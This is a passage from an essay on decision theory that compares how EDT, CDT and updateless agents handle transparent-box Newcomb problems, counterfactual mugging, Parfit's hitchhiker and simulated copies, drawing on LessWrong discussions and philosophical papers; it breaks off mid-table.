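DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, gives the rival explanation of the conflict. He builds on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats a person's earlier and later selves as separate decision-makers who should each do what is best from their own perspective. In his view, the later self mostly shares the earlier self's values but has different evidence. Both would like the big box to be full, but the later self is certain of what it contains, and nothing the later self does can make the money more likely to be there.

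Christiano argues against treating updating as a step that comes before the decision. Suppose a mathematical statement has a 50% chance of being true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time displays "true". Someone offers a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. For one person this is a bad bet, worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −$9.01.

Now suppose the universe contains *N* copies of this person, each with their own calculator and the same offer. The person follows EDT, cares about the copies' total winnings, and assumes their own choice determines the choice of every copy that sees "true". If the statement is true, 0.99*N* copies see "true" and together win $0.99*N*. If it is false, 0.01*N* copies see "true" and together lose $10*N*.

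- Updating first to 99%, the person values the bet at 0.99 × 0.99*N* − 0.01 × 10*N*, or about +$0.88*N*, and accepts it.
- Keeping the prior of 50%, the person values the bet at 0.5 × 0.99*N* − 0.5 × 10*N*, or about −$4.5*N*, and refuses it.

The person who updates counts the calculator's display twice, once in the probability of the statement and again in the number of copies that see "true". Christiano infers that an EDT agent should use its prior in the calculation, and that "updating" is only a description of what the calculation then does. If he is right, an EDT agent that ignores the full-box worlds has to justify this by saying that it doesn't care about them, because it can't justify it by saying that it has updated.

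DiGiovanni replies in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that the double count is a problem only for an agent that both follows EDT and cares about its copies' winnings. He thinks it would be bizarre to adjust one's beliefs about the world to suit one's decision theory or altruism, because he takes beliefs to be basic and governed by their own principles. In his view, once a coin has landed, the world in which it landed the other way "simply doesn't exist", and he sees no reason to decide as if it might.

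Each description suits some cases better than others. When only one world is real, DiGiovanni's is closer to how most people would explain taking the money: they would say that the box is empty, not that they had stopped caring about anyone. In the two-city case, a change of evidence can't fully explain the choice. Both copies exist and both know it, so a copy that would let the other stub its toe must care more about itself. A contributor to the discussion under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* tries to combine the two descriptions, suggesting that this kind of updating may be correct only for people with indexical values. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes another way to take the dispute out of decision theory, tracing the puzzling recommendations to a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self.

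### Wei Dai's three designs for a selfish agent

The idea that an observation can change what an agent values is older than Christiano's post. Dai asked in 2011 how a selfish agent could work at all, given that people aren't born with a detailed description of themselves in their brains. He listed three possible designs:

1. The agent's utility depends on what it perceives. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run.
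2. The agent's utility depends on the state of the world and never changes. When someone builds the agent, they write a detailed description of it into its utility function, so that it always values whoever fits the description.
3. The agent's utility depends on the state of the world, but changes as the agent learns. It starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

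The empty-box self in Christiano's account is an agent of the third design. It cared about the full-box self until it saw something that the full-box self doesn't see. An agent that values what it perceives would also take the $1,000, since it will never perceive the $10,000. But an agent with a fixed description of itself could keep valuing both later selves if both fit the description. If it followed UDT, it would leave the small box. It would be selfish in the ordinary sense of caring about only one person, and its later selves would still agree with the plan.

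Dai points out that only the design with the fixed description is reflectively consistent, meaning an agent built that way would see no reason to rewrite how it decides. Agents with the other two designs refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, though they would have wanted to be agents that pay. He thinks people may nevertheless have one of these two designs, or may have started with one and later fixed their values in place. He leaves open whether they should freeze their selfish values or rewind them to an earlier state.

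One contributor argues that people naturally care about their own pains because they are connected only to their own nervous systems and feel no one else's. Dai replies that this is the perception-based design, and that it brings back the conflict between the egoist before it is copied and the copy that chooses.

### Benya Fallenstein's worlds without an observer

In 2014 Benya Fallenstein, another contributor to LessWrong, proposed interpreting updating as a kind of indifference. In this interpretation, an agent never rules out the worlds that conflict with its evidence, but it doesn't care what happens in worlds where it doesn't exist as a conscious observer with that evidence. Fallenstein proved that such an agent makes the same choices as one that updates, as long as its policy doesn't affect whether it exists as such an observer.

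This condition fails in the transparent-box problem if the agent treats the box's contents as depending on its policy. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the self that sees a full box is choosing between "always leave" and "take only if full". If it updates on seeing the full box, it compares $10,000 for leaving with $11,000 for taking, and takes. If it keeps its prior and gives zero weight to every case in which it doesn't see a full box, it compares 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900 for leaving with 0.01 × $11,000 = $110 for taking, and leaves. The factor P(O) is 99% under one policy and 1% under the other, so it doesn't cancel.

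The empty-box self prefers "leave only if full" to "always leave" whether or not it updates. "Always leave" is worth $0 to it either way, while "leave only if full" is worth $1,000 if it updates and 0.99 × 1,000 = $990 if it keeps its prior. Christiano's main example therefore still holds. But narrow concern alone doesn't explain why a full-box self would take the small box. That self must also hold the contents of the opened box fixed while it compares its acts.

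A further difficulty, raised by Fallenstein, is that giving a world zero weight amounts to giving it a utility of zero, so the choice of zero point matters when the policy affects how likely the agent is to face the full box. If the full-box self measured its payoffs from $10,500 instead of from $0, leaving would be worth 0.99 × (−500) = −$495 and taking would be worth 0.01 × 500 = $5, so it would take. Such a shift doesn't change which option has the higher ordinary expected utility. The indifference reading needs a value for not being there, and Fallenstein can find none in the usual idea of updating.

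Fallenstein's main objection is an example in which the indifferent agent and the updating agent both choose wrongly. A predictor wakes someone in the year 2100, when humanity is either thriving or extinct, with equal prior probability. If humanity is thriving, the predictor gives the person a button only if it expects them to press it; if humanity is extinct, only if it expects them not to. Pressing the button only hurts the person. The predictor is right 99% of the time, humanity's survival is worth 1,000, and the injury is worth −1.

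| How the person evaluates | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on having the button | 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = 989 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 |
| Keeps the prior, ignores worlds without the button | 494.5 | 5 |
| Follows UDT | 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1 = 499.5 | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 |

Someone who updates presses the button, because having the button and pressing it is strong evidence that humanity is thriving. The indifferent agent's values are half as large, so it makes the same choice. But pressing can't save anyone, since it affects only whether the person gets hurt and in which circumstances the predictor hands over the button. Fallenstein concluded that updating is hopeless as a general method and that agents should use an updateless theory.

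The example counts against a rather strange set of preferences, those of someone who cares a great deal about humanity, but only in worlds where they are holding the button. A complete egoist, who doesn't value humanity's survival, would have no reason to press the button under any of the three calculations. Fallenstein grants that some extremely selfish agent might really have the strange preferences and should then press, but doubts that any reader has them. Having them would mean not caring about a version of yourself that was exactly the same as you until five seconds ago.

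### Partial concern and fixed weights

As a middle ground, Dai suggested in reply that an agent might care less about worlds in which it doesn't exist without being indifferent to them. Or its utility function might have two parts, one about others that never changes and one about itself that changes with what it observes. This second suggestion is close to how Christiano later described himself.

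Dai's test case is a version of counterfactual mugging. In the standard version, the predictor asks the loser of a coin toss for $100, and pays a winner $10,000 if it expected that player to pay after losing. Dai reduces the $10,000 to $101. An agent that follows UDT and gives both outcomes of the toss equal weight still pays after losing, since the policy gains 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 100 = $0.50 on average. An agent that has lost and gives the winning outcome a weight of λ relative to its own pays only if 101λ is more than 100, so λ must be above about 0.99. In the standard version, λ only needs to be above 0.01.

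The same calculation works for the empty-box self. Suppose it keeps its prior, counts its own payoff in full, and gives the full-box self's payoff a weight of λ. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, "always leave" is worth 9,900λ to it, and "leave only if full" is worth 100λ + 990. It leaves the $1,000 if λ is above about 0.10, so a player who keeps an eighth of its former concern for the full-box self would follow the plan.

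An agent that follows UDT can care more about one copy of itself than another, as long as the weight it gives each copy never changes with what it observes. Dai made this point in reply to a proposal that the dispute between CDT and functional decision theory is mostly about words, because a CDT agent cares only about the copy it finds itself to be, while an agent that follows functional decision theory cares about all copies equally. He thought the proposal was otherwise fair.

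Suppose that each copy in the two-city case can give up $1 so that the other copy gets $2.

| Weight on the bell copy and the silent copy | What the earlier man wants | What the bell copy does | What the silent copy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, fixed | Both give | Gives | Gives |
| 3 and 1, fixed | Only the silent copy gives | Keeps | Gives |
| 1 and 1 at first, later 1 for oneself and 0 for the other | Both give | Keeps | Keeps |

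With weights of 3 and 1, the bell copy's dollar counts for 3 and the $2 it could give away counts for 2, so it keeps the dollar. The silent copy gives up a dollar that counts for 1 to provide $2 that counts for 6. It accepts this lopsided arrangement because it uses the same weights. The copies conflict only in the last row, where the weights change.

An earlier self in the transparent-box problem could likewise care more about the empty-box self from the start. If it gave that self about ten times the weight of the full-box self, the same ratio as a λ of 0.10, it would plan for the empty-box self to take the $1,000, and neither later self would depart from the plan. An empty-box self that has only just acquired these weights also takes the money, but it acts against its earlier self's plan.

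The weights an agent places on its copies can't account for every difference between UDT and CDT. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins who always reason the same way, each player might want only to shorten its own time in prison and not care about the twin at all. A player who follows UDT still cooperates, because the same computation produces both choices and mutual cooperation means less prison than mutual defection. A player who follows CDT defects, even though it has the same goal.

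## Who gains and who loses when the selves disagree

Christiano describes the empty-box self as being in conflict with very similar copies of itself, which suggests that a full-box self loses money when the empty-box self takes the $1,000. A commenter on his post pointed out that if the empty-box self leaves the small box, the full-box self doesn't get any more money and only becomes more likely to exist. The commenter called this a nitpick, but it means the conflict is over the full-box self's chance of existing rather than how much money it gets.

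### More money or a better chance of existing

"Always leave" and "leave only if full" differ only in what the empty-box self does. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, they turn out as follows:

| | Always leave | Leave only if full |
|---|---|---|
| Full-box self | $10,000, with probability 0.99 | $10,000, with probability 0.01 |
| Empty-box self | $0, with probability 0.01 | $1,000, with probability 0.99 |
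| Average | $9,900 | $1,090 |

If the policy changes from the first to the second, the full-box self still gets $10,000 and the empty-box self gets $1,000 more. Neither later self loses if we count only what each gets when it exists, but the earlier self counts the change as a loss of $8,810.

That loss comes entirely from the shift in which self is likely to exist. If the probabilities stayed at 99% and 1%, the extra $1,000 for the empty-box self would raise the average by $10. But the change also moves 98 percentage points of probability from a self with $10,000 to a self with $1,000, which lowers the average by 0.98 × $9,000 = $8,820.

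In the transparent-box problem, each later self's payoff depends only on its own act. If the full-box self takes the $1,000 while the empty-box self leaves it, the full-box self becomes $1,000 richer but far less likely to exist, and the empty-box self still gets nothing.

An empty-box self that still cares about the full-box self might do so in either of two ways. It might care how well the full-box self does if there is one. Then it has no reason to pass up the small box, however much it cares, because the full-box self gets $10,000 regardless. Or it might care that there is a full-box self with $10,000, which does give it a reason to pass up the small box. The earlier result, that a player who keeps about a tenth of its concern for the full-box self will follow the plan, assumes the second kind of concern, because the calculation multiplies the full-box self's payoff by the probability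 that there is a full-box self.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in the 2009 LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging*, one self loses money so that another can gain it. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid after tails. Nesov stipulates that nothing else in reality depends on the player's choice, so the tails self gets nothing in return for its $100.

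The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. Each self has a one-half probability of existing under both policies, since only the coin determines which of them exists. The tails self controls whether the heads self gets $10,000.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay, and an agent that follows UDT pays. The entry treats the verdict of timeless decision theory as undefined, but adds that Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the predictor makes the offer repeatedly, because paying then improves the player's chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. Repetition changes who benefits, though, because the self that pays may collect the reward in a later round, which makes paying an ordinary investment.

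The tails self can object that the $4,950 is an average over two worlds, one of which it knows isn't real. In a discussion on LessWrong, one contributor called the argument from the average circular because it is meant to show that the other world counts, but the average already counts it. Another replied that people study decision theory to guide their future choices, and that anyone thinking about the case in advance still faces both outcomes. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* similarly attributes the probabilities of one half in the average to the viewpoint of someone who hears about the problem without knowing how the coin fell. This explains well why the earlier self wants the tails self to pay, but it doesn't identify any benefit to the tails self.

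The average also depends on what else the player thinks might happen. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the original request and nothing to anyone who would have paid. The commenter then imagines a magic box from which No-mega emerges with probability *p* and the usual predictor emerges otherwise. A player who would pay can expect 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars, and a player who would refuse can expect 10,000*p*, so refusing is the better policy if *p* is above about 0.33. An agent that follows UDT would then refuse too.

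The heads self and the tails self can disagree even if there was never an earlier self to make a plan. Fallenstein considered a predictor that tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody could ever have been unsure of the result. In 2010 Fallenstein argued that nobody had therefore ever had an incentive to become someone who pays, and that one should refuse. By 2014 Fallenstein favoured paying, because the people who would have lived under a green sky reason as we do. If the sky had been green, we would have been the merely possible people, and a predictor's guess about our choice could still have affected the real world.

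### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and the LessWrong contributor cousin_it independently came up with a symmetrical version, which Leong describes in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. A perfect predictor tosses a coin, tells the player the result, and asks for $100 whichever way the coin landed. The predictor then pays the player $10,000 if it predicts that the player would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

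| Heads self | Tails self | Heads self ends with | Tails self ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pays | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pays | Refuses | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Refuses | Pays | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuses | Refuses | $0 | $0 |

Each self saves $100 by refusing, whatever the other would do, but if both refuse, each misses out on $9,900. This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, except that only one of the two players ever exists. An agent that follows CDT refuses after either result and ends up with nothing.

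The case avoids the charge of circularity because a player who pays after either result ends up $9,900 ahead however the coin lands, so there is no need to average over a world that the player knows isn't real. Leong concludes that looking only at the world one is in doesn't quite succeed even by its own standard. cousin_it takes the case to suggest that an agent that cares about its counterfactual selves is more rational than one that doesn't, since he couldn't think of a situation where the uncaring agent is certain to get more. No-mega arguably creates one by paying $10,000 to a player who would refuse. But No-mega rewards refusal directly, and one can invent a being that rewards any disposition.

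A critic of Leong's argument objected that someone can consistently pay here and refuse in counterfactual mugging. If the heads self and the tails self reason alike, a heads self that pays can infer that it would also have paid after tails, so the predictor will give it $10,000 in the actual world. It can infer this without choosing a policy or caring about the tails self. An EDT agent can therefore pay in this case, as long as it regards its own choice as good evidence of what its other self would do. In counterfactual mugging, the tails self can infer nothing that would make paying worthwhile.

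One proposed repair is to raise the price to $200 after tails and leave it at $100 after heads. Paying $100 then no longer implies that one would have paid $200, and if both selves pay, the heads self still gains $9,900 and the tails self $9,800. The repair is rather weak when the prize is $10,000, because almost any reasoning that leads someone to pay $100 would also lead them to pay $200. The case gives a self a reason to consider how its counterpart would act, but it does not support the tails self's sacrifice in counterfactual mugging.

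### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a traveller stranded in the desert whose rescue depends on a promise. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a driver offers to take the traveller to the city for $1,000, which the traveller would withdraw from a cash machine on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

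If we count death as $0 and survival as $1,000,000, the two policies are worth:

- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × 999,000 = $989,010
- Refuse on arrival: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

Once in the city, the traveller is safe and keeps $1,000 by refusing to pay the driver. Agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse for this reason, and since the driver can usually predict this, most of them die in the desert. The traveller's policy on paying changes the probability of reaching the city, but the self that the driver leaves behind dies under either policy.

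One commenter on Christiano's post considered this case identical to the transparent-box problem and felt he should pay the driver, even though Christiano finds it intuitive to take the small box. The two cases match closely if the predictor considers only what the player would do in front of a full box. The rescued traveller then corresponds to the full-box self, because each gives up $1,000 under a policy that made its own existence likely.

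The comparison with the rescued traveller is much less close for the empty-box self under the stricter rule, "always leave". A traveller who pays the driver can feel that the policy has done something for them. The empty-box self gives up $1,000 and gets nothing in return, under a policy that makes its existence unlikely, since the box is empty only when the predictor errs. This may be part of why paying the driver seems natural to people who would hesitate to leave $1,000 next to an empty box.

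### Which selves are in conflict

The table shows what changes when a later self follows the earlier self's plan instead of keeping its money. In the transparent-box problem, the later self is the one that sees the empty box. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, it is whichever self the coin toss produces, and its counterpart acts the same either way.

| Case | Another self's payoff | Probability of each self | Is any later self worse off under the plan? |
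|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | Unchanged | Full-box self rises from 1% to 99% | Yes, the empty-box self loses $1,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Unchanged | Rescued self rises from 1% to 99% | Yes, the rescued self loses $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Rises by $10,000 | Unchanged | Yes, the tails self loses $100 |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | Rises by $10,000 | Unchanged | No, both are $9,900 better off than if both refused |

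None of the four cases changes both another self's payoff and the probabilities.

Counterfactual mugging and the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma are conflicts between later selves. In counterfactual mugging, the same choice determines whether the tails self keeps its $100 and whether the heads self receives $10,000, so one can gain only if the other loses. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, each self would like to keep its own $100 while the other pays, but both prefer mutual payment to mutual refusal, so they would have reason to agree to pay if they could.

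In the transparent-box problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, the later self conflicts only with the earlier self. If the empty-box self takes the $1,000, or the rescued traveller keeps the $1,000, no other later self gets less money, but the earlier self's prospects are worse. The idea of cooperating with one's past self, from *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, fits these two cases particularly well, as does the thesis of *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* that the right answer depends on when someone asks the question. Both descriptions fit counterfactual mugging less well, where the past self favours paying but the heads self gets the money.

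Another comment on Christiano's post makes nearly the same distinctions, for an agent that stops its values from changing so that its later selves carry out the plan. The commenter thinks that most of the benefit comes from changing which selves are likely to exist and from transfers that help one self at another's expense, and that trades benefiting all the later selves add little, because selves that are similar enough could often arrange them without fixed values. The prisoner's dilemma is such a trade, the transparent-box problem changes which selves are likely to exist, and counterfactual mugging is a transfer. For a transfer, the earlier self must decide how to weigh one later self's gain against another's loss. This is easy when the loss is $100 and the gain is $10,000, but it would be harder if the sums were close or one later self needed the money more.

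*Two Types of Updatelessness* divides the cases differently, by whether the self that makes the choice also receives the gain. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside" because the gain goes to another possible self that the chooser no longer believes in. Agent Simulates Predictor, a relative of Newcomb's problem in which the player can work out what the predictor forecast, is given as an "all-upside" case. According to the post, updateless reasoning there is better for the player in the situation the player is in. A reply to the post argues that the gains go to different possible selves in both cases. On that view, the cases differ because the chooser in counterfactual mugging exists whatever it does, while the chooser in Agent Simulates Predictor can stop its own world from existing by acting differently.

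The transparent-box problem shows why the reply's distinction is more useful here. With a flawless predictor, players who always leave the $1,000 see a full box and get $10,000, while players who always take it see an empty box and get only the $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 therefore appears to have no losers. At 99% accuracy, however, one in a hundred players who always leave it sees an empty box and goes home with nothing. In both versions, the policy works by changing who exists.

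### Having been likely to exist

If a later self cares how likely it was to exist, the rescued traveller and the full-box self each have a reason to give up $1,000, because a policy of giving it up raised their probability of existing from 1% to 99%. The same concern gives the empty-box self another reason to take the $1,000. "Always leave" gives it a 1% chance of existing and no money, while "leave only if full" gives it a 99% chance and $1,000. It could leave the money only for the sake of something other than itself, such as the earlier self's plan or the existence of the full-box self.

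The question of whether anyone does the full-box self a favour by making it more likely to exist is close to an old one in population ethics. In a paper in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert argue that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. The usual objection is that if someone never exists, there is nobody for whom this is worse. If the objection is right, the empty-box self can't wrong or harm a full-box self by making its existence unlikely. The empty-box self might still think the world is better with a $10,000 winner in it, but that is not concern for the winner's own sake.

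Even if existing is good for someone, it doesn't follow that they should choose whatever would have made their existence likely. Schwarz illustrates this in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, the man might well not exist. An agent that follows the theory therefore has children. Schwarz counts this against the theory, because the man already exists and remaining childless would not change that.

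The hitchhiker case doesn't require such a strange interest. The traveller in the desert already exists and wants to live, and so has an ordinary reason to want to be someone who pays. But that reason belongs to the earlier self, and the rescued self already has everything the plan was meant to secure.

The argument so far treats each later self as a party with its own interests. Someone who thinks the person matters, rather than its separate selves, can reply that the player exists whichever box turns up and is simply $10,000 richer if the box is full. On this view, the commenter's correction makes little difference, and the earlier self's average measures something the player has at stake throughout. But the empty-box self can accept this only if it still identifies with the player who would have found the box full, and on Christiano's account it stopped doing so when it looked.

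## Copies inside the predictor's simulation

If the predictor makes its forecast by running simulations detailed enough to have experiences, several copies of the player exist. A copy that sees an empty box can't tell whether it is the real player or part of the forecast. Christiano thinks the conflict between the copies is starkest in this version. But the uncertainty also gives some players a new reason to leave the small box behind.

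### Two simulated copies and a real one

The predictor runs two simulations of the player, who sees a full box in one and an empty box in the other. It fills the real box if both simulated copies leave the $1,000. The real player then looks at the boxes and chooses, so there are three copies in all.

Suppose a copy sees an empty box and cares only about its own future. If it is simulated, leaving the $1,000 can only benefit a person outside the simulation, whom it no longer cares about. If it is real, it gains $1,000 by taking the money. Christiano puts the chance of being real at 50%, so taking the money is worth $500 to this copy on average and leaving it is worth nothing. He thinks the copy would have no reason to go along with the plan even if someone explained the whole set-up to it.

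An altruistic copy wants a real person to have the money and doesn't mind which copy that is. Suppose it expects the full-box copy to leave the $1,000. If the altruistic copy is simulated, leaving the money gets the real player $10,000 instead of the $1,000 beside an empty box. If it is real, leaving the money costs $1,000. At a 50% chance of each, leaving is better by 0.5 × 9,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $4,000. It should leave the money as long as it thinks the chance that it is simulated is above 10%.

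The post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* uses the same reasoning to argue that a CDT agent would leave the small box in Newcomb's original problem. This requires no backward causation, because a simulated copy acts before the predictor fills the box. A reply to the post compares the agent's uncertainty to that of someone who knows they are descended from a famous person but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Such a person could still think about causes and effects.

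The argument works only if a simulated agent cares about its real counterpart's payoff. The post states this assumption and acknowledges that the theory may fail when it doesn't hold. The theory does fail for Christiano's selfish copy.

Under this assumption, a CDT agent also pays in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the predictor simulates the player only if the coin lands heads. A copy that is asked for $100 is then in the simulation if the coin landed heads and in reality if it landed tails. If the copy gives each possibility a 50% probability, its expected gain from paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same average that the earlier self calculates before the toss.

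### When the choice changes the odds of being real

Christiano's 50% depends on what the player does. If both simulated copies leave the $1,000, the real player sees a full box, and the only copy that sees an empty box is simulated. If either simulated copy takes the $1,000, the real player sees an empty box. The table assumes that the simulations are perfect and assigns equal probability to copies that see the same thing.

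| Policy | Real player sees | Chance that an empty-box copy is real | Chance that a full-box copy is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave | Full box | 0% | 50% |
| Leave only if full | Empty box | 50% | 0% |
| Always take | Empty box | 50% | 0% |
| Take only if full | Empty box | 50% | 0% |

The 50% figure is therefore correct for an empty-box copy that will take the money, but the correct figure may be zero for one that will leave it. The copy needs a belief about where it is in order to choose, but that belief depends on what it will choose.

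A commenter on Christiano's post used this to argue that everyone should always leave the small box, even people who care only about the real world. The commenter reasoned that someone who takes the $1,000 from beside a full box can't be in the real world, so the money is worthless to them. They should therefore commit to leaving it whenever the box is full. Given that commitment, someone who leaves the $1,000 beside an empty box can't be in the real world either, so they lose nothing by leaving it.

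The step about the full box works for a selfish copy that follows EDT, provided that the empty-box copy leaves. If the full-box copy leaves too, it has a 50% chance of being real and having $10,000, which is worth $5,000. If it takes, it is certain to be simulated. Its act is therefore evidence about whether the box is real, whereas in the ordinary transparent-box problem the act gave it no new evidence about the box's contents.

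The step about the empty box is weaker. A selfish copy that sees an empty box gets nothing if it leaves the $1,000, and has a 50% chance of getting a real $1,000 if it takes it. The copy loses nothing by leaving the money, but it gives up a chance to gain. If it takes the money for this reason, the real box is empty, and the copy that sees a full box is certainly simulated, whatever that copy does. A selfish player who follows EDT therefore still ends up with $1,000. The commenter's conclusion holds, however, for someone who cares about how much money the real player gets, whoever that turns out to be.

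A CDT agent can't reason in quite this way, since taking the money doesn't cause it to be real. It has to settle on a belief about where it is and then compare the effects of its acts. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, deal with the circle by looking for *ratifiable* policies. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it, and has the beliefs that go with this expectation, can find no act with better effects than the one the policy prescribes. Applied to the empty-box copy, assuming that the full-box copy leaves, the test gives these values:

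| | Expects to leave, so is certainly simulated | Expects to take, so is simulated with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic copy | Leave: $10,000; take: $0 | Leave: $5,000; take: $1,000 |
| Selfish copy | Leave: $0; take: $0 | Leave: $0; take: $500 |

Only leaving is ratifiable for the altruistic copy, while both options are ratifiable for the selfish copy, though leaving is ratifiable only because it ties with taking. A small chance of error breaks the tie. Suppose the predictor misreads its simulations and so wrongly fills or empties the real box 1% of the time. Even under "always leave", a copy that sees an empty box then has about a 1% chance of being real, so taking is worth about $10 to the selfish copy. For the altruistic copy, leaving is still better by a wide margin.

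### What the simulation is for

A simulated copy also has to guess why someone is simulating it. Another commenter on Christiano's post imagined a predictor with the opposite rule, under which a real player finds $10,000 only if the simulated copy takes the $1,000. An altruistic copy in that simulation would help the real player by taking the money.

Suppose an altruistic copy thinks it has a 50% chance of being simulated, and that any simulation is equally likely to serve the usual game or the opposite one. If the copy is simulated, leaving gains the real player $9,000 in the usual game and loses $10,000 in the opposite game. If the copy is real, leaving costs $1,000. On average, leaving is worse by $750. It becomes better only if a simulation has at least a 58% chance of serving the usual game.

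The copy has some reason to think the usual game is more likely than the opposite one. It sees two boxes and knows the rule that goes with them, and a predictor running the usual game needs to find out what the player does in exactly this position. The copy sees no evidence for the opposite game. But which game is more likely is a judgement about prior probabilities, like how likely No-mega is in counterfactual mugging, and the description of the boxes doesn't determine the answer.

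The predictor might also forecast the choice without simulating anyone. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that this is unlikely for a reliable predictor, because if the predictor couldn't reproduce some process in the player's mind, the player could use that process to make an unpredictable choice. This argument seems too strong, since most players don't try to be unpredictable, and much cruder methods could predict them correctly most of the time. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that perhaps an agent should think it might be anything that is certain to act as it does, including a forecast in the predictor's mind, because what matters is how a thing behaves, not what it is made of.

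### How the three theories come to agree

An agent that takes seriously enough the possibility of being a simulated copy can never fully update on what it sees. Whenever a predictor's decision depends on what the agent would do upon seeing an empty box, there may be a simulated copy who sees one. Seeing an empty box therefore doesn't rule out that the real box is full. Christiano says that the most extreme version of this view makes CDT, EDT and UDT recommend the same choices for agents without indexical preferences, such as the altruist.

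The altruistic empty-box copy shows how this happens. Assume again that the full-box copy leaves.

- Under CDT, a copy that expects to take values leaving at $5,000 and taking at $1,000, because it might be the simulated copy whose act causes the predictor to fill the box.
- Under EDT, leaving is evidence that every copy in front of an empty box leaves. The real player then gets $10,000, against $1,000 if they all take.
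- Under UDT, "always leave" is worth $10,000 and "leave only if full" is worth $1,000.

The theories give different figures but lead to the same choice, because two of their usual differences are absent here. The copy hasn't ruled out the worlds in which the box is full, and it wants the same outcome as every other copy. A copy with selfish (indexical) preferences still disagrees with the others about who should have the money, so it still has a reason to take it.

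The agreement also depends on the assumption about the full-box copy. If each altruistic copy is certain that the other would take, they can fail in the same way as the first version of UDT. "Always take" is then ratifiable, even though it gets the real player only $1,000.

Christiano doesn't fully accept the extreme view. He may still care about worlds he "knows" don't exist, but partly because he isn't sure which worlds are real. The supposedly unreal world might be the real one, and we might exist only in the thoughts of someone there.

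### Sleeping Beauty and a predictor that errs

The probability that a copy is simulated is harder to determine if the number of copies depends on chance. The best-known example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Armstrong (2017) describes in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Experimenters toss a fair coin, put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, and wake her on Monday without telling her the day. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is to determine what probability Beauty should give to heads when she wakes.

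*Halfers* answer one half because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up whichever way the coin landed, so she learns nothing new by waking. *Thirders* answer one third because they treat the three awakenings she could be experiencing as equally likely: Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails.

Cooper and colleagues show that an unreliable predictor can put a player of Newcomb's original problem in the same position. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the big box at random. After tails, it simulates the player and fills the box if the simulated player leaves the small one. Its forecast is right 75% of the time. There is one copy of the player after heads and two after tails, so a halfer thinks the chance of being simulated is one quarter and a thirder thinks it is one third.

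With a prize of $1,000,000, leaving the small box is worth $750,000 by the prior and taking it is worth $251,000. A CDT agent leaves the small box on either view of its chances. With a much smaller prize, the two views can lead to different choices. Suppose the big box holds $2,500 when full:

- By the prior, leaving is worth 0.75 × 2,500 = $1,875 and taking is worth 0.25 × 2,500 + 1,000 = $1,625, so leaving is better by $250.
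- A CDT agent that is a thirder finds leaving better by 1/3 × 2,500 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about $167.
- A CDT agent that is a halfer finds leaving worse by 3/4 × 1,000 − 1/4 × 2,500 = $125.

The thirder's figure is the prior's $250 divided by 1.5, the expected number of copies. Dividing by a positive number can't turn a gain into a loss, so the thirder follows the best policy here. The halfer gives too little weight to being simulated. Armstrong notes that a halfer using EDT generally makes the same decisions as a thirder using CDT. The EDT agent already accounts for the extra copies by treating its choice as evidence of theirs, as in the earlier calculator example.

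### How general the result is

In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that any policy that is best by the prior is ratifiable for a CDT agent that reasons like a thirder, as long as only exact copies of the agent depend on its choice. Cooper and colleagues ask whether this still holds when the agent's choice is linked to something less similar, such as a twin who reasons in nearly the same way.

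They describe the link with a *dependence function*, F. If the agent cooperates with probability *p*, then F(*p*) is the probability that the other party cooperates. They then look for simulations that would produce the same link. If the other party ran two simulations and cooperated only when both did, for instance, F(*p*) would be *p*². Whether this works depends on the shape of F:

| Method | Condition on F | Result |
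|---|---|---|
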